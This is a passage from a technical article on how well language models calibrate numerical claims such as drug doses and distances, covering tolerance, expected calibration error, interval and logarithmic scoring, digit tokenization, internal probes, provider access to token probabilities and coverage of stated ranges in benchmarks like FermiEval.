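# Calibration of Numerical Claims in Language Model Outputs: Doses, Distances and Other Quantities

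## What a calibrated number is and how it is scored

Language models often make numerical claims, such as how much of a drug to take or how far one city is from another. They state these claims in the same even tone whether the number is right, slightly off or wildly off, so readers need some other sign of how far to trust it. Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to claims matches how often those claims are right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand numbers, about 800 of them should be correct.

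"Correct" is harder to define for a quantity than for a name. Suppose a model says that two cities are 2,303 km apart when the true distance is 2,280 km, and that the usual daily dose of a drug is 50 mg when doctors prescribe 5 mg. The distance is 1% too long, which would hardly affect anyone's travel plans, but the dose is ten times what doctors prescribe. A grader who marks answers only right or wrong gives both a zero.

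This happens in real tests too. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, gave 12 models the calculations that medical physicists do when they turn a radiotherapy prescription into a delivered dose, and accepted answers within 0.5% to 2% of the reference, depending on the task. The four strongest models made only five real errors between them, but in three of those a decimal point had slipped and the dose was out by a factor of ten. Claude Sonnet 5.5, further down the ranking, left out a standard correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of one kind. In the benchmark's printed example that omission changes the machine setting by 3%. Each mistake counts as one wrong answer. (Nor is 3% harmless here, since an error in such a calculation can affect every patient treated with it.)

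### Four signals of doubt

A model can signal doubt about a number in four ways, and the least precise is wording. "Roughly 2,300 km" contains a hedge and a rounded figure, but a reader cannot tell whether it means 2,250 to 2,350 or 2,000 to 2,600. Such wording is also hard to grade. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and excluded 54 answers containing "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because it had set no rule in advance for scoring them.

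Stated confidence is more definite because the model writes out a probability that its answer is right, such as 80%. These probabilities tend to be coarse. Michael and colleagues found that, on one task, 91.4% of the confidence figures from the ordinary chat models they tested were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps at length before they answer.

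A stated range gives a lower and an upper bound with a confidence level, for example "between 1,900 and 2,500 km, with 90% confidence". Models sometimes give a range unprompted. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027 and got 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. That range is hard to score because it has no confidence level. Ranges that miss the true value one time in ten are well calibrated if the stated confidence is 90%, but overconfident if it is 99%.

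A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, which in a number are often a digit or a group of digits, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Chat users do not see these probabilities, though some providers release them to developers. They differ from the confidence a model states in its answer, and the evidence on which of the two works better is mixed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested both on 200 records of professional text with four possible meanings and found 88.5% accuracy from the probabilities of candidate phrases and 81.5% from the probabilities that the model printed. Michael and colleagues, working with GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, found little difference between the two, with stated confidence often slightly better calibrated. They point out that their comparison is flawed because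 the models had reasoned in writing first, and once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is nearly certain to follow.

### Tolerance decides what counts as right

Tolerance is the margin of error within which a number counts as correct. Often it is relative. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which 99% of the answers are numbers, uses

relative error = |answer − truth| / |truth| × 100%.

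If the truth is 543 million, an answer of 543.1 million is wrong at a tolerance of 0% and right at 0.1%.

Relative tolerance doesn't make sense for a quantity with an arbitrary zero, such as longitude. One percent of the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is about 36 km on the ground, while one percent of London's is about 90 m, only because London is near the zero meridian. Coordinates need an absolute tolerance, a fixed number of degrees or kilometers. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing gene activity in single cells, uses relative and absolute tolerances, as well as an asymmetric one that allows different amounts of error above and below the true value.

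Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, set the margin question by question for a collection of short factual questions. For Lilongwe they accept any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022, a strip less than 5 km wide. The older grading instruction had demanded agreement to the last significant figure, and the automated grader applied it erratically: it could not settle on a grade when a model gave 180 stars an hour as an astronomer's classification rate and the reference was 200. Rewriting the numerical answers as acceptable ranges, with the same 1,073 questions, raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones.)

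The shift is only two points, but most of those questions do not ask for a number. It can be much larger when every answer is a calculation. *QCBench* (2025) graded 24 models on chemistry problems at several tolerances. From the strictest tolerance to the loosest, Gemini-2.5-flash's score rose from about 33% correct to about 66%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from about 17% to 43%.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so anything that changes accuracy also changes calibration. If Gemini-2.5-flash had written "50% confident" beside every one of those chemistry answers, the same output would have been overconfident by 17 points at the strict tolerance and underconfident by 16 at the loose one.

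Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and minimum age and asks it to estimate the age of death, along with the probability that the estimate falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%, so the models were badly overconfident. For a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%, so the same models were mildly underconfident. The models were given the tolerance and adjusted their confidence to it, but not by enough. The test covers only one kind of question, and the life tables may have been in the training data, but for any quantity, calling a model overconfident means little unless the tolerance is given.

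### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of stated confidence is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The grader sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 100%.

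Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 28 of the second (70%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Plain overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus average accuracy, is only 0.78 − 0.73 = 0.05, because underconfidence in the second group partly offsets overconfidence in the first. ECE includes the size of both gaps but not their direction, so the two figures should be reported together. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.025, while Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had an ECE of 0.267, with an average confidence of 79.8% in guesses that had a 53.0% chance of success.

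A model that gets 73% of its answers right could reach an ECE of zero by reporting 73% confidence in every answer, which would not help its user decide which numbers to check. For quantities, another weakness is that ECE treats all wrong answers alike, so a dose ten times too large counts the same as one that is off by 3%.

### Coverage, sharpness and honest scores

Stated ranges bring the size of the error back in. Coverage is the share of questions whose true value falls inside the range, and it should match the confidence level: 90% ranges should contain the truth nine times in ten. (They seldom do; the best of the 11 models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 79.1%.)

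Coverage alone is easy to game. "Between 0 and 21,000 km" is true of the distance between any two places on Earth, and a forecaster who gives that range for nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth will get almost exactly 90% coverage. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the aim that most later work follows, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, while measuring calibration also requires the true values. Because good coverage doesn't guarantee sharpness, conformal prediction, which widens ranges by an amount learned from past errors, can repair coverage and still leave ranges too wide to use.

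To rank models, it helps to have one score that takes account of both properties, and the score should give a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this precisely. Write S(P, Q) for the average score of a forecaster who reports the distribution P when outcomes follow Q. With higher scores better, the rule is proper if

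S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes Q can never expect a better score from reporting something else. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test, including one that allows a margin of error. FluSight, a US challenge for forecasting influenza, until its 2018/2019 edition used a score that counted all the probability a forecaster had placed within a set distance of the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that practitioners found this score easy to interpret but that it is improper. For example, a forecaster might think doses of 4, 5 and 6 mg equally likely, and be scored on the logarithm of the probability placed within 1 mg of the truth. If the forecaster honestly puts a third on each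 value and the truth is 4 or 6 mg, only two thirds of the probability counts. Reporting 5 mg with certainty gets full marks whichever of the three values is true, so the forecaster can expect a better score by hiding the doubt. LifeEval avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability that the guess lies within the margin, which makes the honest answer the best one to give.

### The interval score

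For ranges, the standard proper score is the interval score, which many papers call the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler. With a lower bound L, an upper bound U and a confidence level of 1 − α, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth lies outside the range.

Lower scores are better. A 90% range has α = 0.10, so each kilometer of width adds 1 point to the score, and each kilometer by which the range misses the true distance adds 20.

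The cities in the earlier example are 2,280 km apart. A range of 2,000 to 2,200 km is 200 km wide and ends 80 km below the true distance, so it scores 200 + 20 × 80 = 1,800. A range of 1,900 to 2,500 km is three times as wide, but it contains the true distance, so its score is just its width, 600. Lower scores are better. A range of 2,200 to 2,350 km also contains the true distance and would have scored 150, because the score still penalizes width.

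The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster moves the upper bound of a 90% range outward by 1 km. The extra width always adds 1 point, but the penalty drops by 20 points if the truth lies beyond the bound. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a truth beyond the bound is more than 1 in 20. The forecaster gets the best expected score with an honest 90% range, which leaves exactly 5% of the probability above the upper bound and, by the same reasoning, 5% below the lower one.

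A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery suggests that reporting coverage and average width side by side is not enough to grade ranges. They compared three methods for producing 95% ranges on 100,000 forecasts of an artificial series, and all three covered the truth almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the smallest average width, 3.79, produced ranges that shrank to a single point just when the series was hardest to predict. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for ranges that followed the real uncertainty, which were a little wider on average at 4.00. This matters for language models because narrow ranges on the hardest questions are what a user would most want to avoid.

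### Why quantities need logarithms

The interval score is in the units of the question, which makes scores hard to compare when a test mixes questions. For the drug with a correct dose of 5 mg, a model that gives a 90% range of 40 to 60 mg scores 20 + 20 × 35 = 720. This counts as much better than the 1,800 for the distance range that fell 80 km short, although that range missed by less than 4% and the lowest dose in this one is eight times the correct dose. Writing the dose in micrograms would raise the score from 720 to 720,000.

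The usual remedy is to take logarithms of the bounds and of the truth before scoring. The score then depends on ratios instead of differences, so the units cancel. If the true value is 5 mg, the range 40 to 60 mg has a width of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 and a penalty of 20 × ln(40/5) ≈ 41.6, for a total of about 42. A range of 4 to 60 mg contains the truth, so its score is just its width, ln(60/4) ≈ 2.7.

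| Truth | 90% range | Score in original units | Score in natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,280 km | 2,000 to 2,200 km | 1,800 | 0.81 |
| 2,280 km | 1,900 to 2,500 km | 600 | 0.27 |
| 5 mg | 40 to 60 mg | 720 | 42 |
| 5 mg | 4 to 60 mg | 56 | 2.7 |

On the log scale the overdose stands out as the worst answer by a factor of more than ten, which seems right.

Qin and Andriushchenko score this way because their questions run from fractions to values above 100,000, and on the raw scale errors on the largest values would dominate the score. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, go further and ask only for the power of ten. The answer to their question about how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10 to the 13th, and a range of 12 to 14 spans a factor of 100. The score remains proper because taking logarithms keeps values in the same order, so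 the 5% point of a distribution is still the 5% point after the change of scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that an error in logs is close to a percentage error when the forecast is near the truth. The 2,303 km answer, for instance, is off by 0.01 in logs, or about 1%.

One drawback of logs is that they are undefined for zero and negative numbers, so this method cannot score a range of "0 to 10 mg". In their own application, Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every value before taking logs. This has little effect on large case counts but would distort small doses: 0.05 mg and 0.5 mg differ by 2.3 in natural logs, but by only 0.36 after adding 1. They also found that switching to logs changed the ranking of COVID-19 forecasting models, and they note the opposing argument that a score that grows with the quantity draws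 attention to the situations that matter most for public health. That argument works for deaths in different regions but is much weaker for a test that mixes milligrams with kilometers.

### Pinball loss and CRPS

The pinball loss scores a single quantile, which is a value that the truth should fall below with a set probability τ. If the truth is higher than the quantile, the loss is τ times the gap; if it is lower, the loss is 1 − τ times the gap. A model that gives 2,200 km as its 95% quantile loses 0.95 × 80 = 76 if the truth is 2,280 km, and 0.05 × 80 = 4 if the truth is 2,120 km. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds, rescaled. For the range 2,000 to 2,200 km and a truth of 2,280 km, the lower bound loses 0.05 × 280 = 14 and the upper bound loses 76. Multiplying their sum, 90, by 20 gives the same 1,800 as before.

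The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles a full probability distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and y the truth. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 from the truth upward and 0 below it. For a bare number with no stated doubt, this is simply the absolute error, so an answer of 2,200 km scores 80. A model that puts half its probability on 2,200 and half on 2,300 km scores 25. Bracher and colleagues show that a weighted average of interval scores at many confidence levels comes close to the CRPS, which is handy when a forecaster gives only ranges.

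### Overdose and underdose

Which score to use depends on the consequences of errors, as an example from Bracher and colleagues shows. Two forecasts of a count have averages of 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, ranks the forecast centered on 60 higher because it is more spread out and gives 190 a slightly higher probability. Bracher and colleagues' weighted interval score ranks the forecast centered on 80 higher because it was nearer. If the count is hospital beds, the second ranking is more useful, because a planner who prepared for the 95% point of the forecast centered on 80 would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118.

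Distance from the correct dose, though, doesn't show whether an error is too high or too low, and the harm often depends on which it is. On a log scale, 50 mg and 0.5 mg are equally far from 5 mg. In milligrams the overdose is the larger error, 45 against 4.5, but only because a dose cannot fall below zero. Neither scale accounts for the drug's effects. A tenfold overdose of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, while a tenfold underdose leaves the patient in pain. With an antibiotic for a severe infection, the underdose may well be more deadly. The range of 4 to 60 mg has the same problem despite its respectable score of 2.7, since a patient given the dose at the top would receive twelve times too much.

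An asymmetric score can account for some of the difference in harm between overshooting and undershooting. If each milligram too much does 19 times the harm of each milligram too little, the pinball loss with τ = 0.05 weights the errors in the right proportion, and the best single number to give is the 5th percentile of the distribution, well below its median. An asymmetric tolerance is a cruder way to do the same thing. Both require someone to decide, for each drug, how much worse one direction is, and a general benchmark of numerical questions can't supply that judgment. It can, however, report the penalties for overshooting and undershooting separately, as Bracher and colleagues do for epidemics, so that a clinician can see whether a model's numbers tend to be too high or too low.

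## How a model writes a number and what its digit probabilities show

The scores described so far apply to a finished number, but a language model writes a number one token at a time and assigns probabilities to the tokens. Measuring a model's confidence in "2,280 km" from these probabilities therefore requires knowing how the model splits "2,280" into tokens.

A tokenizer splits text using a fixed vocabulary, which engineers usually design to compress text, without special regard for numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, so texts need fewer tokens and take less computation to process.

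When tokens hold several digits, the first token of a number may not show the number's size. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) found by inspecting its tokens, so it writes 2280 as "228" and "0", and 22800 as "228" and "00". Both start with the same token as 228, and only what follows distinguishes the three numbers. With a comma, "2,280" splits into "2", the comma and "280". Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, and both models became much better at arithmetic. Single-digit tokens avoid these arbitrary boundaries but, as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out, they don't indicate magnitude, since the token "2" is the same in 2 and in 2280.

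### Step by step

Suppose a model that writes each digit separately has just written "The usual dose is". It picks one of the possible next tokens (often the most probable), adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it writes 5 as the first digit, the dose could still be 5 mg, 5.5 mg, 50 mg or 500 mg. A unit after the 5 ends the number, a decimal point fixes the 5 in the units place, and another digit makes the number at least 50.

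Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, note that the decimal point and the end of the number often come late in the token sequence, particularly in large numbers. One token near the end can cause a tenfold error, like the slipped decimal points that Nusrat found in radiotherapy calculations.

### An exact number and its neighbors

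The probability that a model writes one exact number is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(number) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(stopping, given all the digits)

An invented example shows why this says little about closeness. Two cities are 1,000 km apart, and a model estimates the distance digit by digit, without commas. Its first digit is 9 with a probability of 55% and 1 with a probability of 45%. After a 9 it always writes a second 9, then a 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 with 20% each, and stops. After a 1 it always writes two zeros, then a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with 20% each, and stops. That gives ten possible answers, from 995 to 1,004 km, and for the two in the middle

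P(999) = 0.55 × 1 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.11
P(1000) = 0.45 × 1 × 1 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.09.

Every answer lies within 5 km of the truth, so the model is certain to be right to within 1%, even though no answer has a probability above 11% and the spread looks like a wild guess. The near-even split between 9 and 1 on the first digit hardly matters to a traveler, although it looks like serious doubt. The numbers 999 and 1000 have no digit in common, and the token probabilities don't show that they are close.

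The first digit's probability can also overstate the model's confidence in the whole number. Suppose the same model gives 5 a 98% probability as the first digit of a dose, and is then equally likely to write the unit or a zero. The probability is then 49% for 5 mg and 49% for 50 mg.

Averaging over the tokens, which developers do to avoid penalizing long answers for their length, doesn't help here. The geometric mean for "50 mg" is (0.98 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 79%. For "999", counting the stop as a token, it is (0.55 × 1 × 0.20 × 1)^(1/4), or about 58%. The dose scores higher even though it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

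Two models that assign the same probabilities to the same distances can also give different answers if their vocabularies split numbers differently. Suppose a second model has exactly the same probabilities for the ten distances but uses three-digit tokens. Its first token is "100" with a probability of 45%, or one of "995" to "999" with a probability of 11% each. If both models always choose the most probable next token, the first starts with a 9 and gives a distance below 1,000 km, while the second starts with "100" and gives a distance of 1,000 km or more.

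What a reader wants is the total probability of all the numbers within the tolerance:

P(close) = sum of P(number) over every number within the tolerance

To calculate the probability that a model's answer falls within a range, one has to add the probabilities of every token sequence that expresses a value in that range, including different spellings of the same quantity ("1000", "1,000", "one thousand"). The alternative is to estimate it by sampling many answers and counting those that fall within the range. Methods that build ranges from token probabilities have to compute this sum or approximate it.

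### Marbles in a bag

Adding up the branches only helps if the model's probabilities are sensible. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested this using prompts that make the right probabilities clear. In one, a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, Tommy reaches in blindly, and the model has to continue the sentence with the color of the marble he draws. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when it should have been about 50%.

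They ran 165,000 such color problems on 12 models, eight of them open and four from OpenAI, varying the colors, counts and wording. They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting of probability needed to turn the model's distribution into the correct one, counting both how much moves and how far. A score of zero means the two are identical. With two colors, probability can only move from one to the other, so the score is √2 times the probability on the wrong color. For example, if the counts are 51 and 98, the correct split is 34% to 66%. A model that puts all its probability on the larger count has misplaced 34 percentage points and scores 0.48.

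Lovering and colleagues compared the models with some very simple strategies:

| Strategy or model | Average distance | Probability misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger count | 0.15 | 11 points |
| Random assignment | 0.27 | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 points |
| Everything on the larger count | 0.47 | 33 points |
| Everything on the first color named | 0.71 | 50 points |

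GPT-3.5 did best of the 12 models and Yi-1.5-34B did worst, at 0.55, where lower scores are better. The other ten scored between 0.40 and 0.51. The models' main fault is that they give extreme probabilities. None beat random assignment, partly because the random strategy is cautious. It draws two numbers between 0 and 1 and converts them with a formula that never gives either color more than 73%. A random strategy that puts nearly all the probability on one color scored 0.71, far worse than any model.

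Irrelevant details, such as the order in which a prompt names two colors, can also push the probabilities to extremes. When the prompt named purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, regardless of which color had more marbles. When white came first, it favored the color with more marbles in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favor the color named second.

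Much of this seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. That training helped Gemma 2 27B put nearly 100% of its probability on the two named colors, up from 54%. But it also makes the probabilities too concentrated. On the color problems, the spread of the chat models' probabilities (measured as entropy) averaged only 47% of what it should have been.

A number's frequency in ordinary text also matters, apart from any bias toward small digits. Lovering and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in a public collection of 3 trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' private training data. Among the raw models, a larger gap in frequency between the two numbers in a color problem went with worse calibration, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. Among OpenAI's chat models, it went with better calibration. Nobody has a good explanation for the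 reversal, but neither result should occur if only the ratio of the two numbers mattered.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), Kensho, the company behind the study, reran the test with 10,000 new examples per model, and GPT-4o still performed best. GPT-5.2 always favored the larger count, like the strategy in the table, while GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently. The rerun also included GPT-4.1 and its small version, and the small one almost always favored the first color named. Kensho could get probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, so the rerun doesn't show what these models would do if they first worked out that 99 of 197 is about half.

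### From marbles to remembered facts

One can object that a chat model asked for a color should give its best guess, which is red. Lovering and colleagues admit that their standard is a normative assumption, though they did instruct the chat models to match their output to the numbers. They defend the standard by arguing that the harm appears over many uses. A model that always recommends the same restaurant out of hundreds of equally good ones gives no single user a bad answer, but it treats the other restaurants unfairly.

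For doses and distances, the more important limit is that the marble problem has no single right answer, while a question about the distance between two cities does. A model that has learned that distance well should put nearly all its probability on 2,280 km, even though such near-certainty would be a fault in the marble problem. For facts, near-certainty is a fault only when the model has only partly learned them, and the marble problems don't test that case.

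If chat training turns 50.2% into 99.7% when the odds are in the prompt, it might also turn a shaky memory that a dose is 5 mg and not 50 mg into near-certainty, and the digit probabilities would then hide the doubt. Testing this requires comparing probabilities with the truth for recalled numbers. For facts in general, Lovering and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of confidence with accuracy. One found GPT models well calibrated, and the other found the opposite.

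### Reading the number before the model writes it

The model's internal state before it writes any digits may be a better guide than the digits themselves. Piskorz and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B, an older model chosen because it writes every digit as a separate token. They gave it a series of numbers as text, such as the points of a noisy wave, and had it continue the series 100 times to see which numbers it produced. Then they trained a probe, a small network that makes predictions from the main model's internal activations, to predict the typical next number. The probe used the activations at the end of the series, before the model wrote the first digit.

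Numbers of very different sizes are hard for such a probe, because in ordinary training the errors on the largest ones drown out all the others. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split the task in two. One part of the probe picks the order of magnitude,

m = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋,

which is 3 for 2,280 and 0 for 5. The other part predicts the value after division by 10^m, which is 2.28 for 2,280. Multiplying the two back together gives the number. To allow for doubt about the magnitude, the probe does this for the three likeliest magnitudes and adds up the results, weighted by their probabilities. (A model torn evenly between 5 and 50 would come out at 27.5, a number it would never write.)

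The probe found the right order of magnitude in over 90% of cases, so the model's state already contains most of the information about the order of magnitude before the model writes the number. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's mean squared error was 0.006 for both the average and the median of the model's 100 answers, and 0.015 for the number the model writes when it always takes the most likely token. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that this number is harder to predict because it is a by-product of writing digit by digit. Their explanation fits the invented example of two identical forecasts with different answers.

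A second probe, trained with the pinball loss, predicts the spread of the model's answers as seven quantiles: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. The 50% quantile is the median, and the other six are the endpoints of the 50%, 90% and 95% ranges. On the artificial series, the 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers, depending on the scale of the numbers.

This coverage measures how often the probe's range contains the model's own answers, not the true value, so high coverage doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. Suppose the right dose is 5 mg, but a model asked 100 times always answers between 40 and 60 mg. A probe that predicts a range of 40 to 60 mg has perfect coverage by this measure, even though its range excludes the right dose. Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's single best numbers with the true next values, and its error was about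 the same as the model's own (0.0562 against 0.0555 for the average). The probe can therefore replace asking the model 20 to 25 times and uses less computation, but it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

Each new model also needs a new probe, and a probe's ranges are less reliable on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. Piskorz and colleagues tested the probe on real series, such as birth and air passenger figures, from 31 collections. When it was trained on all the collections, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's answers. That share fell to 82.1% on collections left out of training, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

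Continuing a series is also quite different from recalling a dose, because the earlier values in the prompt show the rough size of the next one. A prompt like "The usual dose is" contains no such clue. The same kind of probe might work for recalled numbers, but we can't tell from this experiment.

A probe can learn to predict directly whether an answer is correct if its training examples are labeled right or wrong. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) did this with four small models in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* On trivia questions, the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 87% to 90% of the time, compared with 79% to 84% for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning. But trivia answers are mostly names and words, and a label of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't measure how far off a number is.

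### Which models release their probabilities

Probes need access to a model's internals, and even token probabilities have become hard to get. Developers call these probabilities logprobs because the software reports their logarithms. OpenAI's current models don't supply them, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists logprobs among the settings that developers must remove from their requests. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty. xAI's *Chat Completions* describes the same behavior for Grok 4.20 and all newer models. On Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether their absence from these models was a bug, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply was that the Gemini 3 models are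 meant to work this way.

Some slightly older models give more access to token probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token often ended in a server error. The alternatives are essential for numbers. With only the chosen token, a developer would see 55% beside the 9 of "999" and could not tell that the other 45% leads to 1,000.

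The full probabilities are still available for open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, as O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* notes in criticizing what closed providers hide. Some of these models are recent and large, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose latest version came out in August 2026 according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Users without the hardware can turn to a hosting company such as DeepInfra, which returns up to 20 alternatives for each token. One reading may not be enough, because logprobs from hosted models usually vary between identical requests, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes.

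With a closed model, a developer can still ask the same question a hundred times and look at the spread of the answers, as Piskorz and colleagues did with Llama. But this means paying for a hundred answers to check a single dose or distance, and if the model recalls the same wrong number each time, the narrow spread will be falsely reassuring.

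## How often the truth falls inside the ranges models state

Most providers now hide token probabilities, but any chat model can still state a range. Researchers have checked such ranges for competition puzzles, news forecasts, population statistics and effects calculated from data. The ranges were nearly always too narrow, often by a lot.

### Powers of ten

In October 2025 Epstein and colleagues released FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. These are called Fermi questions after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to estimate quantities that nobody had measured. Each answer is an exponent of ten. One question gives the weight of all humans as about a trillion pounds and asks for the weight of all ants, and the answer is 11 (100 billion pounds). Another asks for the force on a tennis ball served at 120 mph, and the answer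 is 3 (about 1,000 newtons).

Epstein and colleagues fitted statistical corrections on half of the questions and held out the other 500 for testing. A model had to answer in under 256 tokens with two whole numbers, the base-ten exponents of its lower and upper bounds. It could give the same number twice if its confidence in a single power of ten was high enough.

On average, the 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. They missed about 175 of the 500 answers, whereas well-calibrated ranges would miss about 5. Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested confidence level rose from 90% to 99.8%, although that change reduces the allowed misses from one in ten to one in 500. A forecaster with normally distributed uncertainty would need to make the ranges nearly twice as wide.

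The main models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, all inexpensive and from 2024 and 2025. Epstein and colleagues also ran three open models, the smallest with 1.1 billion parameters, and found the same overconfidence. The 65% figure is therefore not an estimate for the strongest models of late 2026.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues attribute the flat coverage to what they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution over the possible answers, but that in any single query the model uses only one continuous slice of it, holding a share β of the total probability, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The position of the slice changes at random from query to query.

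Take β = 0.65 and a query in which the slice runs from the 20th to the 85th percentile of the full distribution. To give a 90% range, the model trims 5% of the slice from each end. That is 0.05 × 65 = 3.25 percentage points, so the range runs from the 23.25th to the 81.75th percentile and holds 58.5% of the full distribution. A slice in another position would give the same share. In general,

coverage = β(1 − α),

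where 1 − α is the requested confidence level. At a higher level the model trims less, but it can't get back anything outside the slice, so coverage levels off at β.

For GPT-4o-mini, a β of 0.65 gives these predictions:

| Requested level | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Every prediction is within 5 points of the observed value, but this is weak evidence for a tunnel. Under the formula, coverage should rise by about six points between the 90% and 99% levels, but observed coverage fell before it rose. A flat line at 0.62 fits the three observations better than the tunnel. With 500 questions, each observed figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The data can't distinguish a tunnel from a model that ignores the confidence level in its prompt.

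The answer format may also contribute to the flatness. Suppose a model's uncertainty about the ants follows a bell curve centered on 11, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The matching 90%, 95% and 99% ranges extend 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 powers of ten to either side. Rounded to whole numbers, all three become 10 to 12. This rounding can't explain why so many ranges miss the truth, because it widens two of the three ranges here.

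### When the whole distribution is in the wrong place

The formula also assumes that the truth falls in each part of the model's full distribution as often as the distribution predicts. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong power of ten, its stated range will miss the truth even if it accurately reflects that distribution.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open-weight models repeatedly answer estimation questions, including FermiEval's 500 test questions. They split the error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varies between answers. On the FermiEval questions, the shared part made up 89% of the variance for the median model. A model that got a question wrong was usually wrong in much the same way each time, so averaging thirty answers reduced the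 error by only about 1%.

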